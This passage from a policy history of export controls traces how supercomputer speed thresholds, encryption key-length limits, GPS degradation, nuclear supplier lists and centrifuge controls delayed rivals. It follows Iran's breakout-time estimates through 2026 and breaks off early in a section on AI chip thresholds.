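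The embargo may still have made those missiles more expensive or less reliable, and outsiders can't see how many parts Russian factories scrap. But it evidently did not stop production, because a factory that can't get the best machine can usually make do with a worse one. Many of the better Chinese machines run on Japanese or German controllers, as Toshiba's machines once ran on Norwegian ones. Allied governments can restrict controllers too, but a controller is much easier to smuggle than a machine two storeys high.

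## Computers, encryption and satellite navigation, 1979 to 2000

Propeller-milling machines were hard to hide, and only a few firms could make them. The same was true of computers until Apple and IBM turned them into consumer goods, and by the mid-1980s factories around the world were making them by the million. Encryption software was even harder to control, because anyone with a copy could make another for free. The United States gave away its satellite navigation service and kept only the ability to degrade it.

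### Controlling computers by their speed

Until the mid-1980s, American firms needed the Commerce Department's approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. The department dropped this requirement for basic personal computers in January 1985. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, explains that officials had no practical way to track small machines sold by so many dealers.

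Supercomputers still looked controllable. In 1984 the United States and Japan, which made nearly all of them, agreed to coordinate their exports, at first by keeping a list of the ten or so fastest models. In 1991 they replaced the list with a performance threshold, above which a computer needed special safeguards. They measured performance in Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials could calculate a computer's rating without running it, by adding up the operations its processors could perform in a second and adjusting for the length of the numbers they handled. The rating did not account for software or the buyer's intended use, so two computers with the same rating could differ greatly in usefulness.

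The early thresholds below come from Goodman and colleagues, and the later ones come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress.

| Date | Threshold (Mtops) | What it governed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Licences for civilian buyers in China, Russia, India and similar countries |
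| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 | The same |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 | The same |
| August 2000 (announced) | 28,000 | Licences for all buyers in those countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 | The same |

The threshold that defined a supercomputer rose almost a thousandfold in eleven years, doubling about every thirteen months, because ordinary commercial machines kept passing it. A separate, lower threshold determined whether a computer needed any licence at all. According to Washington Monthly, it was still 12.5 Mtops in 1993, while manufacturers were preparing to mass-produce machines of up to 200 Mtops, the fastest of which would have counted as supercomputers under the 1991 definition. That February an employee of Silicon Graphics, whose workstations were used to create the dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park*, asked President Clinton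 to lift controls that now covered her company's products.

Makers reached these speeds partly by putting many ordinary processors in one machine. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a computer with two processors for $128,000 and the same model with eighteen for $1.2 million. A buyer could legally import the small version and make it much faster by sliding in more processor boards, and the seller might never find out. By 2002 a single Intel Itanium chip was rated at 6,500 Mtops and a popular server held 32 of them, which is reportedly why the threshold rose to 190,000 Mtops.

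Buyers could also link separate workstations over an ordinary network. The government had no approved way of rating such a cluster, and all the parts were on open sale. But the network was ten to a hundred times worse at moving data than the connections inside a purpose-built parallel machine. Clusters therefore suited jobs that split into independent pieces, such as trying every possible key to a code. They did badly at weather forecasting, where the calculation for each patch of sky constantly depends on results from the patches around it.

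India used the same commercial parts to get round the controls. In 1986 its weather bureau received an American Cray supercomputer under safeguards that kept other Indian scientists from using it. The safeguards may have protected the Cray, but Indian engineers, annoyed by them and by the price, began building their own machines from Western microprocessors. In 1992 they introduced the Param 8600, which had 64 processors and was several times faster than the 1991 threshold. India later installed Param machines in Russia and other countries.

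### Goodman's two-sided test

An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete. Goodman and colleagues proposed a way of choosing new ones. A threshold should be higher than the speed of any computer that the target countries can build or obtain despite the controls, since a lower one tries to stop sales that officials can't stop. It should also be lower than the speed that important military work requires, or it will let through the machines that matter. If no number meets both conditions, the government should give up controlling computers by speed. (The whole exercise also assumes that the target has the skills to use the machines for military work.)

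In mid-1995 they put the lower limit at about 4,200 Mtops, the speed of the best machines that owners could expand themselves. One group of military uses, including processing radar images, started at around 7,000 Mtops, and another, including weather forecasting for military operations, started at around 10,000. Any threshold between 4,200 and 7,000 therefore passed the test. But they expected the lower limit to reach 7,600 in 1997, above the starting point of the first group, and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade.

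By 1995, no export threshold could protect the design work on an aircraft like the F-22 fighter. The F-22's designers had used a Cray rated at 958 Mtops, so a threshold would have had to be below 958 to keep an equivalent machine from a rival's designers. The rival could already get computers more than four times as fast, regardless of the regulations.

American designers sometimes used faster computers than they needed. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on an IBM mainframe rated at 189 Mtops, but its senior computing staff thought 0.8 Mtops would have been just enough. For anyone abroad trying to copy the aircraft, working with its advanced materials was a bigger obstacle than the computing.

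Controls on the most powerful computers still had something to protect. Goodman and colleagues estimated that a ship would need at least 120,000 Mtops to process sound in real time from a new kind of towed array, a set of underwater microphones for finding submarines. Linked processors were also very inefficient at this job. But nobody could yet put 120,000 Mtops on a ship, so the United States did not have the capability either.

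Clinton used the study when he revised the rules in January 1996. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, he chose 7,000 Mtops, the top of the range that passed the test. For military buyers there, he chose 2,000, far below what they could already get, according to the study. Officials could not explain to GAO, the congressional audit office, how they had arrived at that figure.

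GAO was just as critical of the study in September 1998, saying that Goodman and colleagues had called machines uncontrollable without evidence. They had said, for example, that a model became hard to track once between 200 and several thousand units were in use, an imprecise threshold. GAO also found that countries such as China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 Mtops from foreign suppliers free of restrictions. American firms dominated the market, and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls.

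That finding is about foreign availability, but Goodman and colleagues were mainly worried about American machines leaking through dealers and second-hand sales. For example, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained more than a dozen IBM computers, and in July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and was fined $8.5 million. After two years of negotiation, the Russians moved the computers to a commercial computing centre in the same town. One case doesn't show how common leaks were, so GAO was right to ask for better evidence.

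The study does suggest a limit on the delay a threshold could add. It assumed that a commercial multiprocessor machine became uncontrollable about two years after its maker first shipped it, when used ones began to be resold. If so, the controls could add roughly two years of delay at most for that kind of computing. They might add a longer delay for the largest supercomputers, which cost over $10 million and needed the maker's staff to install them.

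How much a rival lost by waiting for faster computers also depended on what else it had. A personal computer was enough to design a simple atomic bomb. According to GAO, the Energy Department concluded in 1998 that faster computers could help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on testing, because China had data from past explosions to use in its simulations. A country without such data would gain little from faster computers.

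After the Russian purchases and similar ones by China, Congress made it harder to keep the threshold up to date. It required a report and a six-month wait before the president could raise the computer speed at which exporters had to notify the government. Apple used the rules to advertise its new Macintosh in 1999, showing it surrounded by tanks. In January 2001 Clinton said he wanted to end the computer controls because they lacked a meaningful standard, but the law required him to keep them. The American controls on AI chips since 2022 also use performance thresholds.

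### Encryption and the printed page

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the Cold War, governments could treat it as a weapon because few people outside government worked on it. The American government listed encryption products as munitions and relied on the National Security Agency, its code-breaking service, for advice on which exports to allow.

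Academic researchers undermined this arrangement in the 1970s. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption, which lets two people who have never met communicate secretly. Each can publish one key for scrambling messages and keep another for reading them. In 1977, three researchers at MIT described a practical method, now called RSA.

Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British code-breaking agency GCHQ, had found essentially the same method in 1973, and GCHQ kept it secret. Conditions for possession control were nearly ideal, since the whole capability was on a few sheets of paper inside a secure building. The lead still lasted only about four years, and it ended without any theft. GCHQ did not reveal until 1997 that Cocks had found the method first.

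Once the mathematics of encryption was in the journals, a competent programmer in any country could write the software. An American export ban could stop American firms from selling their versions abroad, but German or Israeli firms could still write their own. The ban could also do little to stop copies from spreading. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. The American government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case.

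Officials also had to decide whether a printed program was a munition. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a textbook containing encryption code but refused permission for a floppy disk with the same code on it. Anyone abroad could type in the code from the book, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the encryption program PGP from books that had left the United States legally. Open-weight AI models raise the problem again because anyone can download them.

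The government could still control the strength of the encryption in American commercial products. In the early 1990s it let firms export software easily if the keys were no more than 40 bits long, which allows about a trillion keys. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley used some 250 linked workstations to break a 40-bit message in three and a half hours. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so the same workstations would have needed about 26 years to break a 56-bit message. The next year, however, a civil-liberties group built a special-purpose machine for less than $250,000 that broke one in 56 hours.

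The government gave way in stages. At the end of 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department, and offered to let firms export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. In September 1999 it announced it would drop most of the remaining limits. The rules of January 2000 let firms sell consumer products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. They also let programmers publish source code online if they notified the government.

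CEPA argues that American software companies were losing to foreign competitors until the export restrictions ended, and that they came to dominate the internet afterwards. It gives no sales figures, and the American companies had many other advantages that could explain their success. But foreign customers, such as a bank in Frankfurt, certainly had a reason to avoid American products whose encryption a student could break in an afternoon.

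The ban partly succeeded from the code-breakers' point of view. A determined foreign government could get strong encryption, but most people use whatever comes with their software, and for several years that was weak outside North America. The ban therefore probably kept a good deal of ordinary traffic readable that would otherwise have been secure. It also did lasting harm, because the weakened encryption modes stayed in widely used software long after the law changed. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites, including American ones, into using them.

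### GPS and the power to degrade it

The American military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its own use, launching the first satellite in 1978 and completing the system in 1995. A receiver works out its distance from each of several satellites by timing their signals. The signals travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so an error of a millionth of a second in a satellite's clock makes the measured distance wrong by about 300 metres.

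The United States gave civilians a free GPS signal but deliberately varied its timing, a practice called selective availability. This could make a civilian receiver wrong by about 100 metres, while military receivers could remove the error with a secret key. The United States thus supplied the basic signal openly but controlled who could have the accurate version.

Engineers soon found a way to correct for the degradation. They put a receiver at a precisely known position, measured the signal's error, and broadcast the correction to users nearby. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, so one part of the American government was spending money to correct errors that another part was introducing. During the Gulf War the military turned the degradation off because it was short of military receivers and many of its soldiers were using civilian ones.

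Clinton ended selective availability, the deliberate degradation of the civilian GPS signal, in May 2000, but the United States could still restore it or jam the signal in a particular region. European governments still approved funding for their own system, Galileo, in March 2002. President Chirac of France had warned that without it Europe would become a vassal of the United States. Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy defence secretary, had written to European defence ministers to object, which is unlikely to have reassured those who worried about depending on Washington. Europe wanted the jobs and the industry as well as protection against being denied GPS.

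China had a more direct military reason to build its own system. A government planning for a war with the United States could see the risk of relying on GPS even without an actual interruption. China approved BeiDou in 1994 and launched the first two satellites in 2000. Some Chinese officers have blamed an interrupted GPS signal for the loss of missiles during exercises near Taiwan in 1996, but that story is unconfirmed, and the exercises came too late to explain the original decision.

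Russia fits the pattern less well. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite of its own system, GLONASS, in 1982, before selective availability began, because its forces could never have relied on an American signal. Most of the satellites failed in the late 1990s for lack of money. The government paid to rebuild the system in the 2000s although GPS was free, and independence from the United States was an important reason.

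Galileo began limited service in 2016 and BeiDou covered the world from 2020, which is 21 and 25 years after GPS was complete. These are very long leads for a technology whose principles were public. The main reason is probably that GPS was free and worked well, so a rival system offered most users little for its enormous cost. Governments had a reason to pay anyway, because the United States might deny them GPS. According to CEPA, a ban had a similar effect on satellite parts, with the European Union subsidising its own component makers after the United States stopped European firms from sending China satellites containing American parts.

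### The end of CoCom

The Warsaw Pact, CoCom's target, dissolved in 1991, before most of these controls weakened. Western governments wanted to trade with its former members and have them join in export controls. The United States wanted to redirect the embargo towards countries such as Iran and North Korea, but CoCom's members could not agree on which countries to target. They dissolved CoCom on 31 March 1994 before a replacement was ready, though most kept their national control lists in force.

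The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe how its rules are weaker than CoCom's. CoCom had been able to block the Cyril Bath Company's sale of metal presses even after the American government approved it. Under Wassenaar, Washington could have licensed the sale without the other members' approval.

Wassenaar members report their sales of the listed civilian goods twice a year, and tell one another within 60 days when they refuse a licence for one of the more sensitive items. They have no rule against undercutting, or selling a buyer what another member has refused. If Germany refuses a licence for a machine tool and Italy then grants one, Italy has broken no commitment and the German firm has lost a customer. A government that expects this has less reason to refuse.

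Governments could still coordinate controls when there were few suppliers and the governments agreed about the danger. The American agreement with Japan on supercomputers was separate from CoCom and outlived it. Encryption had too many suppliers for this to work. In December 1998 the United States persuaded the other Wassenaar members to control consumer encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, but the arrangement exempted software already in the public domain, and each government applied the limit in its own way. In January 2000 the United States stopped limiting key length in its own consumer exports.

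## Nuclear supplier controls, 1968 to 2026

Governments that export nuclear equipment still cooperate more closely than the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement do. If one government in the Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to sell a listed item to a buyer, the others are supposed to refuse as well. Although the Soviet Union was the target of CoCom's embargo, it helped found the group because, like the United States, it did not want more countries to get nuclear weapons.

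By 1968, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had followed the United States in building nuclear weapons, and a monopoly was no longer a realistic aim. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s. The governments that already had nuclear weapons settled for delaying each new country that sought them. The delay gave that country's government time to change its mind, and gave others time to influence it through alliances, trade or threats. The value of any added delay therefore depended on how diplomats used it.

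### The treaty of 1968 and the counting of uranium

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in 1970. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, but they promised not to help anyone else get them and to negotiate towards disarmament. The other countries that signed promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology and could expect help with it.

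India, Pakistan and Israel never accepted this unequal bargain, but nearly every other country did. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counted only nine members known or suspected to have worked on nuclear technology in secret, and wrote that all but Iraq and Syria had given up well short of a bomb. That overstates the treaty's success, because North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared.

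The inspectors concentrate on fissile material because making it is the hardest step in building a bomb (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, 2008). A country can enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235, or make plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the spent fuel. Either route requires specialised plants.

Inspectors can also weigh nuclear material, which they can't do with knowledge. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with the material in storage and ask the government to explain any difference.

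For a long time, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked little beyond what governments chose to declare. Iraq passed its inspections throughout the 1980s while it pursued a secret weapons programme. Since 1997 the IAEA has asked its members to accept wider inspections under an additional protocol, but they are free to decline.

### The suppliers' lists

On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based on newly opened British archives, notes that the reactor came without safeguards, the inspections that normally accompany nuclear sales. Canada had agreed to the sale before the IAEA existed. The explosion did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty because India had not signed it.

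The Non-Proliferation Treaty's article on exports covered equipment but did not specify technology, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*. Bucy's task force would soon call such know-how the most important thing to control. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty. Kissinger, the American Secretary of State, therefore invited France, Britain, West Germany, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union to agree on common export conditions outside it.

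The guidelines that fifteen governments published in 1978 included a "trigger list" of items, such as reactors and enrichment equipment, that could be sold only under safeguards. The governments also promised restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. They could not agree on whether a buyer had to open all its nuclear sites to inspectors or only those connected with the purchase. France rejected the stricter rule, and its officials said they did not want a CoCom for nuclear technology. The group met in September 1977 and then not again until 1991.

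Pakistan found the biggest gap in the list, which covered only goods made specially for nuclear use. In 1976 British officials learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, which control the current to electric motors and are common in lifts, and realised that Pakistan was planning to enrich uranium. The group was not holding meetings where they could raise the matter, so they asked manufacturers to stop selling inverters and approached other governments separately. In October 1978 an official at the Department of Trade reluctantly accepted a licence requirement, though he doubted it would work and worried about the effect on other exports. By the end of that year Pakistan had working centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

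Stewart blames much of this delay on the group having stopped meeting. But British officials also had reason to act privately, because the Soviet Union would have been at any meeting and they feared that involving it would push Pakistan towards Moscow. The United States also had Cold War reasons not to press Pakistan too hard. If the group had still been meeting, it would probably have acted sooner, but perhaps not much more firmly.

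After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered how far Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had advanced. Iraq had bought uncontrolled goods and used them to make trigger-list items, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* In 1992 the group added a second list, of dual-use goods such as machine tools and lasers. France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that year, which made it easy for the group to adopt a stricter rule on inspections. As the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* explains, a buyer of trigger-list items must now accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, while a buyer of dual-use goods needs them only at the site that will use the goods.

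The group has grown to 48 governments. Each still issues its own licences, but according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, members must tell each other when they refuse one so that the others can refuse too. Wassenaar has no such rule against undercutting. Governments have still made exceptions for their friends. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from the requirement for full inspection, although the group had been created in response to India's nuclear test.

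### How the centrifuge spread

A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gaseous form so fast that the heavier and lighter isotopes separate, much as a dairy separator splits cream from milk. The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges but gave up because they kept breaking down. It used gaseous diffusion instead, which required enormous plants and vast amounts of electricity. A small centrifuge plant needs little power and fits in an ordinary building, so it is much easier to hide than a diffusion plant.

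Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war who had helped develop the modern centrifuge in the Soviet Union, took the design with him when he left, much as Samuel Slater had brought English spinning machinery to Rhode Island. He left in 1956 and patented the design in the West, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. From 1958 he reproduced it at the University of Virginia for the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1960 the commission decided that such work should be secret. As a foreigner, Zippe could not do secret work, so he went back to Germany.

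West German and Dutch engineers were also building centrifuges, and their work was unclassified. One American official thought that 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to develop the technology. The United States wanted the German and Dutch governments to classify their research, but a State Department adviser expected the Germans to hesitate because secrecy might make their neighbours suspect them of building a bomb. These exchanges appear in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). The two countries later joined Britain in forming Urenco, a company that enriches uranium for power stations.

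Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, passed Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan in 1974 and went home the next year to run its programme. He knew which European firms supplied Urenco, and he bought from them. Urenco kept all its drawings and machines and lost only its control over who else could use them. Pakistan tested its first bombs in 1998, though it could probably have built one a decade earlier.

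From the late 1980s, Khan's network sold designs, parts or whole centrifuges to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Israel Defense's *Unraveling North Korea's Centrifuge Program* describes him sending North Korea 24 centrifuges and receiving its engineers at his laboratory. Bucy's task force would have put this combination of hardware and teaching near the top of its list of dangers. The network also commissioned parts from a factory in Malaysia, where export controls were much weaker than in Europe. Khan confessed in February 2004. The Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb* described his smuggling as apparently the worst case of nuclear proliferation in history.

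Libya, one of his customers, ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges but never had an enrichment plant running. Much of the equipment was still in its crates when Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme in December 2003. Like the spinning mule that reached Philadelphia in 1783, the machines were of little use without people who understood them.

### Does it matter whether countries can buy the parts?

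Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the State Department, thinks that supply controls have lost most of their usefulness. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that ordinary factories have improved enough for nearly every country to build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or controlled imports. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that technology was once a real barrier, but that the barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. He therefore wants governments to address the reasons countries seek the bomb, such as fear of their neighbours and the desire for status.

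His main evidence is the history of about twenty centrifuge programmes. According to Jenkins, thirteen of the twenty countries managed without outside help. Some programmes started very small; Australia's began with two engineers. In 1960 the American contractor Union Carbide set up a team of no more than fifteen people to see how hard it would be to build centrifuges based on Zippe's. By Kemp's account, the team had a linked set of centrifuges working efficiently within fifteen months.

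Union Carbide also estimated how long other countries would need to produce bomb material with centrifuges. It revised the estimates in 1964 and gave separate ones for countries that knew something about American work.

| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of American work | 1964, with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany or Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
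| Intermediate, such as Israel or Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years, with some imported equipment | 7 years, with some imported equipment |
| Non-industrial, such as Cuba or Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | Could not do it | 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

The two columns for 1964 amount to an official estimate that secrecy would delay an industrial country by three years and an intermediate one by two. By then Union Carbide also expected all but the highly industrial countries to need some imported equipment. Like Groves's forecasts, these were guesses about factories in other countries, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But they suggest that even in the 1960s American officials had reason to think of centrifuge controls as a way to gain a few years.

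Kemp's evidence has limits too. The Union Carbide team had Zippe's results and American workshops, and it built a demonstration that fell far short of a plant able to make enough material for a bomb. Many of the countries in his history, such as Italy and Sweden, were rich and well run. Their success does not show that a poor country with a chaotic government could do the same.

In *Achieving nuclear ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012) found that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects launched since 1970 had definitely failed, and that the others generally took far longer than expected. He blames management, arguing that scientists need to work without constant interference and that a leader who rules through personal favours and threats will not leave them alone. The Carnegie Endowment's review (2013) contrasts Yugoslavia, where Tito ordered his generals to match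 India's test without success, with China, where the capable Nie Rongzhen ran the programme and tested a device after about five years.

China is an awkward example, however, because the Soviet Union gave it extensive nuclear help before breaking off in 1960. The 1970 date is also awkward, because countries that started after it faced the treaty and then the suppliers' lists. If those controls worked, one would expect projects to slow down even if managers were no worse than before. Libya is better evidence for Hymans, since it got around the controls and still failed.

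Kemp agrees with him that running a research programme is the hard part, though he thinks this will stop only a small minority of countries. Kemp also grants that controls can make running a programme harder, as they may have done in Libya and Iraq. On this view, controls add the most delay for countries that would have been slow anyway and the least for a competent, determined government.

Iraq shows how much the delay can matter. It spent much of the 1980s on a wasteful enrichment method that the United States had used in wartime, partly because it could make much of the equipment itself. According to ExportControls.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, it began work on centrifuges in 1987 with an old, inefficient American design, and within months it was having trouble making the parts and running test machines. It then turned to German engineers and suppliers and progressed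 faster. It still had no bomb when the Gulf War ended the programme in 1991, but it might well have had one by then if it had been able to order a plant openly in 1980.

Controls can also give warning of a nuclear program, because a government that can't buy openly has to use front companies and unusual orders, which intelligence agencies may notice, as Britain did with Pakistan's orders for inverters. North Korea tried to buy similar devices from a Japanese firm in 1999 and again in 2003. But the warnings stop if a country learns to make everything at home. In 2013, MIT News reported that Kemp had found evidence that North Korea could make centrifuges and related equipment without the imports other countries were trying to block.

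### Iran and breakout time

Iran bought its first centrifuge drawings from Khan's network in 1987 and kept its programme largely secret until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. It first enriched uranium in a linked set of centrifuges in 2006, nineteen years after it got the drawings. It must have spent some of that time on covert buying and on making parts it could not buy, but it may also have managed the work badly or been in no great hurry. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, though Iran has always denied wanting a bomb.

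American officials came to judge the danger from Iran's nuclear program by breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it decided to. This forecast of the remaining lead time depends mainly on how much enriched uranium Iran has, how highly enriched it is, and how many centrifuges Iran can run. Inspectors can measure all three at the sites they visit. Breakout time doesn't account for secret plants or include the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon.

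The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, when Iran had a few hundred centrifuges. By 2013 it had about 19,000. The sanctions did not stop Iran from making centrifuges, though nearly all were still the crude type that came from Khan, which fits Kemp's concession that controls can keep better machines out of reach. Later American and European sanctions on Iran's oil and banks badly hurt the economy and helped persuade the government to negotiate.

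Sabotage gained less time. Around 2010 Stuxnet, an American and Israeli computer worm, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges, which Iran replaced within months. In April 2021 an explosion, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged its main enrichment plant at Natanz. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, much closer to the 90 per cent that bombs usually need. Iran might eventually have done so without the attack, but the immediate effect was to shorten its breakout time.

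Under its 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran cut its operating centrifuges to about 5,000, shipped out almost all of its enriched uranium and enriched no further than 3.67 per cent. In return, other governments lifted many sanctions. Breakout time rose from two or three months to about a year, the same warning time that the Acheson-Lilienthal committee had hoped to provide in 1946. Critics objected that many of the limits would expire after ten or fifteen years and that Iran's engineers would keep their skills.

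Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, before any of those limits on enrichment had expired, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official, Colin Kahl, told Congress that breakout time had fallen to about twelve days.

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and on 22 June the United States joined in. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working. American intelligence agencies then estimated how long Iran would need to produce the material for a weapon and build one, according to a Reuters report in Ynetnews, *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. These estimates are longer than breakout times because they include building the weapon.

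| Date | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | Material for one bomb | 2 to 3 months |
| 2016 to 2018, under the agreement | Material for one bomb | About 12 months |
| February 2023 | Material for one bomb | About 12 days |
| Before the strikes of June 2025 | A finished bomb | 3 to 6 months |
| After those strikes | A finished bomb | 9 to 12 months |
| Two months into the war of 2026 | A finished bomb | 9 to 12 months |

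By these figures, the strikes of 2025 added about six months. The agreement had added nine or ten months to breakout time and could have maintained that gain for years under inspection. The comparison is rough because the estimates cover different things, but it is hard to argue that the strikes were the better choice.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the heaviest fighting ended in April. The new attacks hit more nuclear sites but did not change the American estimate, partly because most of them were aimed at conventional military targets and partly because of the uranium Iran had already enriched. Before June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if Iran enriched it further. The agency thinks about half was in tunnels at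 Isfahan, but no inspector has been able to check.

Iran stopped giving inspectors access to the damaged sites after the first strikes. A deal in Cairo in September 2025 let them visit some undamaged ones. That month European governments brought back the UN sanctions, and in November Iran said the Cairo deal was over. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that month but no other site.

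The war has therefore undone much of what made fissile material useful to control. The American estimate of nine to twelve months depends on a stockpile that nobody outside Iran can confirm Iran still has or can reach. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that inspectors have also never seen a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran told them about shortly before the first strikes. Trump has repeatedly threatened to bomb another site, Pickaxe Mountain.

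However, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in October 2026 that he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged plants (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). Iran might be waiting or working somewhere else. It presumably has more reason to want a bomb, because the first strikes of the 2026 war killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and a nuclear-armed Iran would have been riskier to attack.

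In mid-November Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said inspectors would not return to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported that Trump had just suggested he did not need a deal. On 17 November American aircraft struck an Iranian missile site on the island of Qeshm.

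## AI chips: from export bans to rented computing, 2022 to 2026

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set a new aim for American export controls. He said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies as fundamental as advanced chips. It had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its rivals.

Officials who want to keep a lead of two generations raise the threshold whenever a better product comes out, and let the rival buy what is no longer new. If they want the largest possible lead, they leave the threshold alone, so the best chip a rival can legally buy falls further behind with each generation. The largest possible lead was Sullivan's aim, and the Biden administration turned it into a rule three weeks later. By the end of 2025, the Trump administration had mostly returned to the older aim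 of a limited lead.

### Why chips, and where their supply narrows

Developing an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute, the computing power that trains and runs the model. Data and algorithms are hard to keep from a rival because much of the data is on the open internet and researchers publish many of their methods. Compute comes from physical chips, which somebody has to make, ship and house in a building with a large power supply. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects that if current trends continue, access to compute will play a decisive part in whether the United States leads in AI.

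Chips were therefore the closest thing AI had to fissile material, but there is no minimum number of chips that gives a rival the capability. A country needs a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium for a bomb, whereas a company with half as many chips can train the same model in roughly twice the time, so chip controls slow a rival by degrees.

The supply chain is long, but a few firms dominate its most difficult steps. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the advanced AI chips on the open market. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of them. Two South Korean companies and one American company make almost all the high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data.

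The tightest bottleneck in chipmaking is lithography, the step that prints a circuit onto silicon with light. The finest detail a machine can print in one exposure is proportional to the wavelength of its light divided by the numerical aperture of its lens, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can take in. That ratio is 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 143 nanometres, for the best deep-ultraviolet machines and 13.5 ÷ 0.33, or about 41 nanometres, for a standard extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine, so EUV prints details about three and a half times finer. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China.

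The EUV machine is keystone equipment in the sense Bucy's task force used. A factory can partly do without it by exposing the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns, but each extra pass takes machine time and adds another chance of ruining the chip.

### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's licensing office, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. It based the chip threshold on a measure it now calls total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

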